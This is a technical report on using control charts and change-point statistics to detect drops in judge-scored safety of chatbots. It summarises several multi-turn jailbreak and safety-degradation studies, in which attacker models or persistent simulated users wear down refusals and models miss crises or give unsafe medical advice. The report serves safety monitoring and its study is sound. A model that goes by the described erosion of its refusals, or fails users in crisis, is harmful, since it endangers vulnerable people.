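# Change-point detection for monitoring safety scores in conversational systems

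## The monitoring problem and its basic terms

Change-point detection is a family of statistical methods for deciding whether, and when, the distribution behind a series of measurements has changed. Factories have used such methods for about a century to detect when a machine has drifted out of adjustment. The same methods can be applied to a conversational AI system, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, once its output is given a safety score. A classifier, a human reviewer or a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) scores a reply, a conversation or a day's traffic, and a higher score means safer or better. The monitoring problem is to detect from the series of scores that the system has got worse, soon after it happens and without too many false alarms.

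Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, puts the problem in a general form. Every completed interaction yields a score. A monitor computes some statistic W(t) from all the scores up to time t, and the alarm time is

T = min{t : W(t) > b},

the first time at which the statistic passes a threshold b. In a monitor that looks for drops, W measures how far the scores have fallen. Methods differ in their choice of W and in how they set b so that false alarms stay rare. Xie's article argues for treating deployed language models as a case of industrial process control; it reports no experiments.

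### Two series to watch

A monitor can track scores turn by turn within one conversation, or track one score per conversation, per day or per model version.

Conversations are short. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tests monitors of reasoning quality, not safety, on mathematics problems given to the model in pieces over 4 to 9 turns (median 6) and on purpose-built dialogues of 100 turns. Even with 100 turns, the monitors had a good chance of catching only very large drops. A daily series, by contrast, grows for as long as the system runs, but a series with one point per model version may hold only ten points after years of work.

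The source of the baseline, meaning the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the score while the system behaves acceptably, also differs between a single conversation and a daily series. Six turns are too few to estimate a conversation's normal level, so its baseline has to come from other conversations. *SafeDream* (2026) describes a monitor for multi-turn jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The monitor subtracts the average over benign conversations from each turn's risk score. As a result, a harmless but unusual conversation starts out away from the baseline. A daily series can take its baseline from its own past scores if the system behaved acceptably during that period and has not changed since.

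An alarm inside a conversation is only useful if something happens before the next reply. Xie lists recalibration, fallback, auditing, human review and suspension of a feature as possible responses to an alarm. Human review and fallback to a more cautious system suit a single conversation. The others are decisions about the whole product and can usually wait until an engineer has looked at the data.

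Monitoring needs both series because averages hide short failures. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares generations of OpenAI's GPT models on emotionally difficult conversations, reports that GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for crisis detection over one scenario but scored 3.6 at the moment when a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm. Averaging over a day dilutes such a failure much further. If one conversation in a hundred falls from 8 to 3 and the rest stay the same, the daily mean falls by 0.05.

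### Change points, false alarms and delay

The change point is the time c at which the distribution of the scores changes. An alarm before c is a false alarm, and an alarm at or after c is a detection. A monitor inside a conversation also needs a deadline. Şenol counts an alarm as a detection only if it comes within 33 turns of the change.

The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. The rate is hard to interpret unless we know whether it applies to one look (a single comparison of the monitor's statistic with its threshold) or to a whole conversation with many looks. Şenol uses the rate per conversation and sets each threshold so that the share of unchanged conversations with any alarm stays below a chosen level.

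For a series with no natural end, even the second kind fails. As *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) points out, the probability of an alarm before the change depends on when the change comes, and for a late enough change it approaches one under any useful rule. Statisticians therefore state how long a monitor runs between false alarms. *CHASM* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in how variables depend on one another, gives the standard pair of definitions, which in the notation used here are

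ARL₀ = E[T | no change] and ARL₁ = E[T − c | change at c].

The average run length (ARL) is the mean number of observations before an alarm. If the process has not changed, this is the mean number of observations before a false alarm. If it has changed, the ARL counted from the change is the mean detection delay. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, say a scheme should be designed so that the run length is long while the process is near its target and short once it has shifted to an unacceptable level.

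The two aims conflict because lowering the threshold b shortens the delay but brings more false alarms. Both quantities are measured in observations, so their practical meaning depends on how often scores arrive. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the theory, gives the example of a delay of 60 samples, which is two months for a daily measurement and one second for a sensor sampled 60 times a second. Most chat conversations are shorter than 60 turns.

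The setting described so far is online detection, where the monitor has to decide as each score arrives, without seeing later scores. Retrospective (or offline) detection searches a finished record. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) names three goals for the retrospective case: testing whether a change occurred, locating it, and inference, which includes attaching a margin of error to the location. An auditor with six months of logs has a retrospective problem, as does an engineer who wants to know which release caused a recent online alarm. Detection delay does not matter to either of them, and both can use the scores from before and after a suspected change.

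### The 3σ chart

The simplest online monitor is the control chart. *What are Control Charts?*, a page of NIST's engineering statistics handbook, describes it as a plot of a measured quantity over time, with a centre line at the mean and a control limit on either side. The limits are wide enough that almost all points fall between them while the process is stable. A monitor for drops needs only the lower limit. The operator estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from a reference period when the system was behaving acceptably, then raises an alarm whenever a later score falls below μ − 3σ. This rule compares each score with a fixed level rather than with the previous score.

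The running example in this report is a chatbot whose daily mean safety score, on a scale from 0 to 10, has a baseline of μ = 8.0 and σ = 0.5. Here σ is the standard deviation of the daily means; scores for single conversations vary more. The lower limit is 8.0 − 3 × 0.5 = 6.5.

If the daily scores are independent and normal, each has a probability of 0.00135 of falling below 6.5 by chance. The average run length, which is the mean number of looks until a false alarm, is one over that probability, or about 741 looks (roughly two years). An alarm on either side of the mean would double the probability to 0.0027 and halve the run length to 370. The threshold of three standard deviations is a convention. NIST calls the equivalent standard of two in a thousand "purely arbitrary" and says the choice depends on how much risk the management will accept.

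Run lengths vary widely around their mean, so even with an average run length of 741 days, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^365, or about 39%. The same limit produces far more false alarms when it is applied to every turn instead of once a day. A service that handles 10,000 conversations a day, each ten turns long, would make 100,000 checks and get about 135 false alarms daily.

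Detection delay follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose that the mean drops, σ stays at 0.5 and the limit stays at 6.5:

| Size of the drop | New daily mean | Chance of an alarm per day | Mean days to the alarm, counting the first bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.0 | 0.00135 | 741 |
| 0.5σ | 7.75 | 0.0062 | 161 |
| 1σ | 7.5 | 0.023 | 44 |
| 2σ | 7.0 | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 3σ | 6.5 | 0.50 | 2 |

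For a chart with limits on both sides at 3.09σ, Lucas and Saccucci give similar values of 54.6 observations for a shift of one standard deviation and 7.26 for a shift of two. So the chart detects a large drop much sooner than a small one. If a system's score slips from 8.0 to 7.5 and stays there, the chart takes six weeks on average to signal the change, because the rule tests each score without using the earlier ones. NIST therefore warns that a process may have changed even though every point lies within the limits, and gives the example of 25 points above the centre line with the next five below it.

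Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924 for use in manufacturing. Two later charts carry evidence over from one observation to the next: the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, and the exponentially weighted moving average chart (EWMA), which S. W. Roberts published in 1959. Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, say the CUSUM is substantially more sensitive than Shewhart's chart.

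### What the figure of 741 assumes

According to Gordon and Pollak, Shewhart's limits address a large, sudden shift in a series of independent, normally distributed observations whose initial mean and variance the user knows. Scores from conversations can violate each of these four assumptions.

- The scores are independent. A model writes each reply with the earlier turns in view, and the same users and topics return from one day to the next, so low scores tend to follow low scores.
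- The baseline is stationary, which means that the distribution of the scores and their dependence on one another stay the same over time. Xie expects the opposite after deployment, because users, prompts and the documents a system retrieves all change, and so does the model.
- The scores follow a known distribution, here the normal. A scale that stops at 10 leaves a good system little room above its mean and a lot of room below it.
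- The operator knows μ and σ. In practice the operator has estimates from a limited number of days or conversations.

*SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* reports more false alarms when observations depend on one another.

The second assumption fails inside a conversation even when nothing has gone wrong with the system. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, turns 4 to 7 contain the most dangerous moments and the largest differences between models, while scores for turns 8 to 10 routinely return to 9.0–10.0 for every model. A single μ for the whole conversation would therefore be too high for turns 4 to 7 and too low for turns 8 to 10.

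The shape of the distribution matters more for some series than for others. In an example from NIST, the number of faults per period follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events) with a mean of 0.8, and the probability of passing the upper 3σ limit by chance is 0.009. An operator charting unsafe replies per day with that mean would get a false alarm about once in 110 days. Safety scores that bunch near 10 with a long tail downwards have the same problem at their lower limit. A daily mean over many conversations is less affected than scores for single turns, because averages of many roughly independent values are close to normal.

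The fourth assumption is easy to overlook because the chart looks the same whether or not its limits are right. If the operator in the running example estimates μ and σ from 30 independent days, the estimated limit has a standard error of about 0.22. If the limit is one standard error too high, at 6.72, the chart gives a false alarm about every 195 days. If it is one standard error too low, at 6.28, false alarms are over 3,000 days apart, but the chart takes much longer to detect a real decline. The average interval over many such charts exceeds 741 days, but the operator has only one chart, and its interval may be much shorter. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes more generally that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases. It therefore distinguishes the run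 length of a user's own chart from the average over all the charts that different reference samples might have produced.

More reference data narrows the range, but with 100 days the same calculation still gives intervals as far apart as about 350 and 1,640 days. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) recommends at least 100 reference samples for a different chart, one that monitors variance. For smaller reference sets, it proposes widening the limits and accepting slower detection. For a daily safety score, 100 samples means more than three months of acceptable behaviour with the same model and much the same users.

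## Choosing a score that falls when safety falls

A long reference period does not help if the score stays level while the system gets worse. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* used a judge model to score every reply on six qualities and combined the scores into a weighted average called the trust score. Between GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5-mini, crisis detection rose from 8.41 to 9.20, while advice safety (the avoidance of harmful advice) fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The rise outweighed the fall, so the trust score went up slightly, from 9.07 to 9.20. An operator who charted only the trust score would have missed the decline in advice safety, as would one who charted only empathy (8.73, then 8.83) or consistency (9.70, then 9.66). Measures of coherence can also stay high while accuracy collapses. Each kind of failure that matters therefore needs its own series, although every extra series adds false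 alarms.

### Scoring turns, conversations or days

Averaging over time also hides failures. In the self-harm scenario from *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, GPT-4o averaged 6.76 over the conversation but only 3.6 at turns 2 and 3. The 3.6 is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and GPT-4o missed the crisis in two of them. In another scenario, where a manipulative user presses for medical advice, o4-mini scored 3.0 to 4.0 for five turns in a row, while GPT-5-mini fell about as low but recovered sooner. Their conversation means, 5.84 and 6.46 respectively, give little indication of how long each model kept giving unsafe advice.

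Dutta and Kandala (2026) turn this into a formal argument in *Mental Health AI Safety Claims Must Preserve Temporal Evidence*. Suppose two conversations have the same summary score but only one was safe. Any rule that receives only the summary must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. For example, the scores 4, 4, 10, 10 and 10, 10, 4, 4 both average 7, but a late failure may matter more if that is when a user discloses a plan to self-harm. Once the order of the scores is lost, neither a better judge nor more data can recover it.

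The argument is sound, but it does not follow that order always carries much information. Dutta and Kandala tested this on 131 counselling conversations between people, 21 of which experts had rated as low quality. The share of the counsellor's turns that were questions or reflections, which ignores order, flagged 19 of the 21, with 55 false alarms among the 110 good conversations. A signal based on how the client's language shifted during the conversation flagged 7, with 13 false alarms, and combining the two caught no more than the 19. (They chose the thresholds on the same data, so all these figures are probably flattering.)

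One score per conversation is enough to test whether one version of a system behaves worse than another. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues gave each of 27 twelve-turn conversations a single score from −1 to 4 for how far the system endorsed unsupported beliefs. Periodic grounding, an intervention repeated during the conversation, lowered the mean score by 0.55 points. The scores cannot show at which turn the conversations diverged.

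Some summaries keep more of the shape. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, scored five-turn conversations with a simulated child on a scale from 1 to 5. They fitted a straight line to the scores to measure gradual decline, and also computed the peak drop

Δ = Q₁ − min(Q₂, Q₃, Q₄, Q₅),

where Q₁ to Q₅ are the quality scores of the five replies. Peak drops reached 0.959 points. Some peak drop appears even when nothing changes, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low. If the five scores are independent and normal with the same mean, Δ averages about one standard deviation. The cause of the drops also matters. They came mainly from generic refusals and a loss of emotional support, and not from a general increase in harmful content, so an operator who read them as leaks of harmful material would have been looking for the wrong fault.

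For a daily series, a count of bad conversations can be far more sensitive than a mean. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a day, of which 20 normally score 3 and the rest average 8. If the 20 become 100, the daily mean falls by 0.04, less than a tenth of σ in the running example. The count rises by 80, and its standard deviation would be about 4.5 if conversations were independent. Real counts vary more because users and topics differ from day to day, but even if the standard deviation were five times as large, the increase would be 3.6 standard deviations.

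### How scores fall in multi-turn tests

A sudden fall can be detected by a rule that tests each score by itself, but a slow decline is better detected by a rule that accumulates evidence over many scores. Several studies have scored every turn, and their results give some idea of which pattern to expect.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese, in which a user seeks help that would breach medical ethics. Two judge models scored each reply from 1 to 10. The median fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Cohen's d, the difference between means in standard deviations, was 0.75 for the first drop and 0.24 for the second, so most of the decline came on the second turn. Part of the decline may reflect the questions rather than the models, since the paper's sample conversation opens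 with a harmless request and the reply scores 10 because there was nothing to refuse. The median also combines very different models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9.0 throughout, while several models specialised for medicine ended below 4.0.

In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested eight models on 500 scenarios in which the danger is explicit from the start, giving 4,000 conversations. In each scenario, a user with serious symptoms announces a plan to self-treat and asks for guidance on medication, then asks two follow-up questions that are the same for every model. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 53.7% turned unsafe at the first follow-up and another 7.7% at the second. Judge error is unlikely to explain changes this large,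 because the automated labels matched physicians' labels 94.3% of the time in a sample of 400 conversations.

The falls were not always permanent. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a safe third one. Scoring only the final reply would have given a failure rate of 53.1%, although 71.6% of the conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. A rule that looks for drops has no earlier, higher score to compare against in the 26.4% of conversations that were unsafe from the first turn. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports a similar case, in which GPT-4o started at 6.0 for crisis detection in a scenario about suicidal thoughts and caught up with GPT-5-mini only around turns 9 and 10.

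*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ran longer conversations and found no steady decline. An attacker model pursued five harmful goals against each of three frontier models for up to ten rounds. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three in round 1 and one in round 2. In the other 11, the scores varied at first and settled near refusal by rounds 6 to 10. This is weak evidence against slow decline, because each pairing of goal and model had only one conversation and the attacker's training examples were all single-turn. The experiment also stopped each conversation at the first jailbreak, so only conversations in which the model had already resisted reached the later rounds.

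*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) found that safety kept declining in much longer conversations. The study tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests. A second copy of each model played a persistent user, and a safety classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Across the six combinations of model and request, the share of safe replies was 85–100% at the start, 38–61% at the 6th reply and 15–44% at the 51st (depths 11 and 101 in the paper, which counts both speakers' messages). For GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, the share fell from 90% at the first reply to 46% at the 6th and 28% at the 51st, a drop of about 9 percentage points per reply at first and 0.4 after that. The study included no human check of the classifier's labels.

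The average safety score across conversations can decline gradually even when each conversation is labeled only safe or unsafe. Each label can only jump, but the jumps can come at different times in different conversations. The same data can therefore require one detection rule for the average and another for individual conversations.

### Comparing a conversation with other conversations

When a score falls early in a conversation, there are few earlier scores to compare it with, and at the second turn there is only one. The baseline therefore has to come from other conversations, preferably from scores at the same turn number.

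Suppose acceptable conversations average 9.5 on the first turn with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 8.5 on the second with a standard deviation of 1.0. If a conversation scores 9.5 and then 6.5, the second score is two standard deviations below the mean for that turn, so a 3σ rule would raise no alarm. Against the first turn's baseline, the same score would be six standard deviations low. Comparing each score with its own turn's baseline also detects conversations that start badly, because a first reply that scores 4 is unusual whatever comes after it.

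The reference conversations also need to be on a similar topic to the one under test. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, crisis-detection scores started at 10.0 in several scenarios where there was no crisis to detect yet, but lower in the crisis scenarios. Pooled over all scenarios, GPT-4o's conversation means averaged 8.41, with a standard deviation of 2.26. A limit at μ − 3σ would be 1.63 on a scale that starts at 1, so almost no conversation could fall below it.

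### Judge noise

Some of the variation in any series of scores comes from the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of replies 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most frequent verdict, and for 28% of the questions, more than 20% did. The test was hard because the pairs were deliberately close in quality, but steady scores matter most in monitoring when replies are borderline.

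Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words, can remove much of this randomness. At temperature 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely word. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. For judges that grade essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 38–100% of the variance between repeated scores to the sampling temperature, which was 0.7.

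A repeatable score can still be wrong. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of answers the same score on three runs at temperature 0, yet two different judges agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's α of 0.627, where 1 is perfect agreement). In *LLM Judges as Raters*, each essay judge had its own bias, so averaging repeated scores made the estimate more precise but did not remove the bias.

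A constant bias does little harm to a monitor as long as the judge stays the same, because it shifts the baseline and the new scores equally. Errors that vary from reply to reply do more harm. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) separates the two by splitting scores into differences between the models that wrote the responses, each judge's general leniency, each judge's reactions to particular responses, and leftover error. Two judges can rank replies in the same order even if one is less lenient and scores consistently lower.

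Averaging over many replies removes most of the reply-to-reply error. In the medical-ethics test by Liu and colleagues, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.643 for single turns and at 0.975 for whole-model averages, each covering about 7,000 replies. The paper reports a reliability of 0.958 for the average of both judges when ranking models, but the same formula gives 0.78 for single turns. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 200 items per task ten times each and found that judge noise was small compared with the range across models, but comparable to the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. A judge that is good enough for comparing versions may therefore be too noisy for an alarm on a single turn.

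Owiredu-Ashley measured where judges disagree in adversarial conversations. Three models scored every reply from 1 for a flat refusal to 5 for full compliance, so a higher score means a less safe reply. All three gave a 4 or 5 to each reply that counted as a jailbreak. They disagreed mostly over whether a reply was a 1, a flat refusal, or a 2, a refusal that acknowledges the topic or offers an alternative. One refusal of a phishing request, for example, received 1, 2 and 1. In several rounds, a single judge would have produced a false alarm or a miss that the median of the three scores avoided.

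Most of the scores were 1 or 2, so the day-to-day variation in a monitor built on this scale would largely reflect how the judge scores refusals. An operator who cares only about compliance could merge the two levels. That would remove the noise, but also any early warning that a shift from flat to softer refusals might give.

### Coarse scales and the ceiling

A coarse score changes only when a reply crosses the boundary between two labels. The test by Jamil and Schmitt, for instance, has three labels, and replies can become less cautious while still counting as safe, before one counts as leaky, the label for partial disclosure. Within one conversation, such a scale can reveal only large changes. Across many conversations, the share of each label can still change in small steps, because at any time some replies are close to a boundary.

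When scores are near the top of the scale, they may barely change even if the system does. In Yagubyan's experiment, replies from GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-4o averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On those tasks, switching from one model to the other would hardly have moved a chart of the mean. A system can also lose much of its margin of safety while still scoring 10.

A strict judge keeps scores further below the maximum, but perhaps not far enough. Arif and colleagues picked the judge that gave the lowest average scores of the seven they compared, and Qwen-3.6-27B still averaged 4.98 out of 5 when the instructions stated the child's age. Harder test conversations or a more demanding rubric would spread the scores out. If neither is practical, the count of low scores is a better series to monitor than the mean, because it does not depend on small differences near the maximum.

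### Scoring the same replies twice

An operator can measure judge noise directly by running the judge twice on one set of replies. Write the two scores of a reply as s₁ = q + e₁ and s₂ = q + e₂, where q is the average score that the judge would give it over many runs and the errors e₁ and e₂ are independent with the same variance. Subtracting one score from the other cancels q and leaves e₁ − e₂, whose variance is twice that of a single error. Therefore

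σ²(noise) = ½ × mean of (s₁ − s₂)²

σ²(real) = σ²(total) − σ²(noise),

where σ²(total) is the variance of single scores across replies.

Suppose the scores of 200 replies have a total variance of 1.00 and the squared differences between the two scorings average 0.72. The noise variance is half of that, 0.36, which is a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the remaining 0.64 is real variance. With 200 pairs and roughly normal errors, the estimate of the noise variance is accurate to about 10%.

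The split shows whether repeated scoring is worth paying for. Averaging two scorings of each reply halves the noise variance, so the total variance falls from 1.00 to 0.82 and the standard deviation from 1.00 to 0.91. A 3σ limit moves from 3.0 points below the mean to 2.7. A judge with no noise would bring it only to 2.4, because the replies themselves differ. Scoring every reply twice would waste money when monitoring a daily mean over 1,000 conversations with one scored reply each, because noise of 0.6 points per score contributes a standard deviation of only 0.02, against σ = 0.5 in the running example.

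The ratio of real to total variance, here 0.64, is a misleading measure of the judge's reliability because it also depends on how much the replies vary. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and varied only the spread of the answers it scored. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. In the example above, doubling the real standard deviation would raise the ratio from 0.64 to 0.88 with no change in the judge. It is more useful to report the judge's noise in points, together with the spread of the replies used to measure it.

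If nearly all the replies score 10 both times, the estimated noise will be close to zero, which is a poor guide to the noise in scores for borderline replies. Sampling replies from across the whole scale avoids this and lets an operator estimate the noise separately for high, middling and low scores.

Scoring each reply twice measures only the randomness in the judge's output. At temperature 0, the two scores will nearly always match, so the estimated noise will be close to zero however many mistakes the judge makes. The real judge in Zhu's experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and missed 0.1% of the points they contained. Repeated scoring would not reveal this leniency because both runs would share it. Rewording the judge's instructions between runs shows how much the scores depend on the wording, but finding a consistent bias requires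 correct labels for at least some of the replies. Those labels also show how many real failures the judge misses, and these misses limit what any alarm threshold can detect.

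## Flagging a drop from the difference between successive scores

The most direct way to look for a drop is to subtract the previous score from the current one. The successive difference is

d(t) = s(t) − s(t−1),

and the rule raises an alarm when d(t) < −c, where c is now a number of points and not the time of the change. Its main attraction is that it needs no estimate of the baseline mean μ. An operator can apply it from the second turn of a conversation or the second day of a new product. It does need σ, because c has to be large enough that ordinary variation rarely exceeds it.

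### False alarms when the scores are independent

While nothing changes, each score is s(t) = μ + e(t), where the deviations e(t) are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then

d(t) = e(t) − e(t−1).

The mean cancels, but the difference contains two random deviations where a single score contains one. The variances of independent quantities add, even under subtraction, so d(t) has variance 2σ² and standard deviation √2σ, or about 1.41σ. A limit three standard deviations below zero is therefore

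c = 3√2σ ≈ 4.24σ.

This holds only for independent scores. If neighbouring scores are positively correlated, d varies less. In the running example, where σ = 0.5, c is 2.12 points. An overnight fall from 8.0 to 6.0 is a difference of 2 points, so it would raise no alarm, although 6.0 is well below the limit of 6.5 on the 3σ chart of the scores themselves.

For normal scores, the chance of a false alarm at each look is 0.00135, and the average run length is again about 741 days. Both rules therefore have the same false alarm rate, so it is fair to compare how well they detect a drop.

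Neighbouring differences are negatively correlated even when the scores are independent. The score at time t enters d(t) with a plus sign and d(t+1) with a minus sign, so the two differences have covariance −σ². Dividing by their variance, 2σ², gives a correlation of −0.5. One unusually low score therefore produces a fall and then a rebound. For example, the scores 8.0, 5.5, 8.0 give differences of −2.5 and +2.5. The fall raises an alarm, and the rebound a day later shows that the drop did not last.

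A fall can also follow an unusually high score, and then it may not reflect a real decline. If the chatbot scores 9.2 one day and 6.9 the next, the difference of −2.3 raises an alarm, although 6.9 is an ordinary score for this system. This pattern is typical of false alarms, because when two independent normal scores differ by D, the higher one is on average D/2 above the mean and the lower one D/2 below it. For a drop at the limit of 2.12 points, the average scores are 9.06 on the first day and 6.94 on the second.

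The rule can also miss a real drop. If the score happens to be 7.2 on the day before the system breaks and 5.5 on the day after, the difference is only −1.7 and the rule raises no alarm.

### One chance to catch a lasting drop

Suppose the mean falls by δσ and stays at the lower level. On the day of the change, d has mean −δσ and standard deviation √2σ, so the chance of an alarm is

P(d < −3√2σ) = Φ(δ/√2 − 3),

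where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. On the following day, both scores in the difference come from after the change. The new mean cancels just as the old one did, and the differences average zero again. From then on, the chance of an alarm is back to 0.00135 per look, as if nothing had happened.

On the chart of levels, the chance is Φ(δ − 3), and it applies at every look for as long as the drop lasts.

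| Lasting drop | Differences: chance at the first look | Levels: chance at every look | Differences: mean days to an alarm | Levels: mean days to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1% | 2% | about 730 | 44 |
| 2σ | 6% | 16% | about 700 | 6.3 |
| 3σ | 19% | 50% | about 600 | 2 |

The long delays with differences occur because, if a drop doesn't trigger an alarm on the first day, only chance variation in the scores can trigger one later. Even when the alarm comes on time, it stops the next day, and an operator could easily mistake that for a recovery.

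A drop must be 4.24σ (2.12 points in the running example) for the difference rule to have a 50% chance of catching it, and about 6σ (3 points) for a 90% chance. Lowering the limit c to two standard deviations of d, or 1.41 points, raises the chance of catching a 3σ drop to only 55%, and false alarms then come every 44 days on average.

### Slow declines

The rule is weakest against a slow decline. If the mean falls by g points a day, then

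d(t) = −g + e(t) − e(t−1),

so each difference shifts by the slope g alone, however far the score has already fallen. Suppose the chatbot loses 0.02 points a day. Its mean will be a full point lower after 50 days, but the chance of an alarm from the difference rule stays at 0.00148 per look, against 0.00135 with no decline. Over the first 37 days, the rule has a 5.3% chance of raising an alarm, and it would have a 4.9% chance if nothing were wrong. The chart of levels is more likely than not to have raised one by then.

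The information about the decline is still there, but it is spread over many differences. Adding them up recovers it, because all the intermediate scores cancel:

d(1) + d(2) + … + d(t) = s(t) − s(0).

The sum is just the current level measured from the first score.

### Using differences to estimate σ

Differences are more useful for setting the limits of a chart than for raising the alarm. The moving range is the absolute value of the successive difference, |d(t)|. For independent normal scores, its mean is

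E|d| = √2σ × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.128σ,

so an operator can estimate σ by dividing the average moving range over the reference period by 1.128.

Slow drift has little effect on this estimate because it changes each difference only slightly, which is also why the alarm rule misses it. Suppose that over 30 reference days the chatbot's mean slides from 9.0 to 7.0 while the day-to-day standard deviation stays at 0.5. The ordinary standard deviation of the 30 scores includes the slide and comes to about 0.79. The slide shifts each difference by only 0.07 points, so the moving-range estimate is still about 0.50. With an average of 8.0, the lower limit is 6.5 using the moving-range estimate and 5.6 using the ordinary one, and the 5.6 limit would miss a serious decline. A single step in the reference period also has little effect on the moving-range estimate, because it affects only one moving range.

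Rigdon, Cruthis and Champ (1994), in *Design Strategies for Individual and Moving Range Control Charts*, therefore recommend a short-term estimate such as the moving range for setting the limits of a chart of single observations. With 30 independent normal scores and no drift, the moving-range estimate is less precise than the ordinary standard deviation, with a standard error of about 17% of σ compared with 13%. It also corrects only the width of the limits. If scores slide during the reference period, their average may be a poor guide to where the centre line should be. If slow drift is normal and harmless for the system, narrow limits will cause frequent alarms.

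### Whether to chart the moving range as well

Some quality control textbooks recommend plotting the moving range on a second chart, next to the chart of levels, with an alarm when the range exceeds an upper limit. This is meant to detect a change in spread, such as when a chatbot starts having more very good days and more very bad ones while its average score stays the same.

Trip and Wieringa (2003), in *Individuals Charts and Additional Tests for Changes in Spread*, calculated the effect of adding the second chart for independent normal observations, with limits on both sides of the mean. The average interval between false alarms fell from 370 observations to 278. The mean delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation fell only from 43.9 observations to 43.1, and for shifts of two and three standard deviations it stayed at 6.3 and 2.0. Simply adding the chart therefore causes a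 third more false alarms and barely speeds up detection of a drop in the mean.

A fairer comparison widens the limits until the pair of charts gives false alarms no more often than the single chart. Rigdon, Cruthis and Champ did this and found the chart of levels alone nearly as efficient as the pair, even for detecting changes in spread. Rahardja (2014), in *Comparison of Individual and Moving Range Chart Combinations to Individual Charts*, also recommends the single chart after matching the false alarms. In Trip and Wieringa's version, the pair's shortest average delay in detecting a 25% increase in standard deviation was 57.3 observations, compared with 61.0 for the single chart. The settings that produced this delay also made the pair a third slower to detect a one-standard-deviation shift in the mean.

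Trip and Wieringa took up the question because of a Philips diode factory. An auditor had pressed the factory to add more alarm rules to its charts, and staff wondered whether they should also monitor the spread. The proposed rule, a simple substitute for the moving-range chart, raised an alarm when two successive measurements fell in opposite warning zones, one between 2σ and 3σ above the mean and the other between 2σ and 3σ below it. In simulations with the factory's other rules in place, this rule accounted for 11.4% of all alarms when the process was unchanged. Its share peaked at 13.1%, when the standard deviation had risen by 25%. An alarm from this rule was therefore very weak evidence that the spread had changed, and the factory did not adopt it.

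Baudin (2019), in *More About the Math of the Process Behavior Chart*, objects to moving-range charts for a different reason. People read charts by looking for patterns, such as several high points in a row, and moving-range charts produce such patterns even when the scores are independent. Each score enters two neighbouring moving ranges, so one odd score raises both. In a simulation of 100,000 independent scores, Baudin found a correlation of 0.224 between neighbouring moving ranges. (For signed differences the correlation is −0.5. Taking absolute values discards the direction of each change, which makes the correlation positive and weaker.) An operator who treats several high points in a row as confirmation of a change may be counting the same score twice.

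Baudin offers two ways to avoid this problem. One is to plot only moving ranges that have no score in common, which halves the number of points. The other is to predict each moving range from the one before and raise an alarm when the prediction error is large. In his simulations, the prediction method gave fewer false alarms than the ordinary chart. It detected increases in the standard deviation of 60% or more just as quickly, but was slower to detect smaller ones. He averaged only ten simulated series, so the comparison is rough.

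According to Trip and Wieringa, Amin and Ethridge defended the moving-range chart in 1998 by arguing, without supporting data, that a user with only the chart of levels cannot directly tell a shift in the mean from a change in spread. The argument has some merit for diagnosis after an alarm. For detecting drops in a safety score, however, the calculations support using differences to estimate σ and levels to raise the alarm.

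### When every conversation has its own normal level

The comparison so far has assumed that the operator knows μ. Inside a conversation this is often untrue, because the normal level depends on the topic and the user. Suppose that the normal level varies between conversations with a standard deviation of τ, while scores vary around that level with a standard deviation of σ. A rule that compares a score with the average over all conversations has to allow for both sources of variation:

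variance of a level around the common mean = σ² + τ²

variance of a successive difference = 2σ².

Subtracting successive scores removes the conversation's own level. In a single check, the difference is therefore more likely than the score itself to catch a sudden drop whenever τ is larger than σ.

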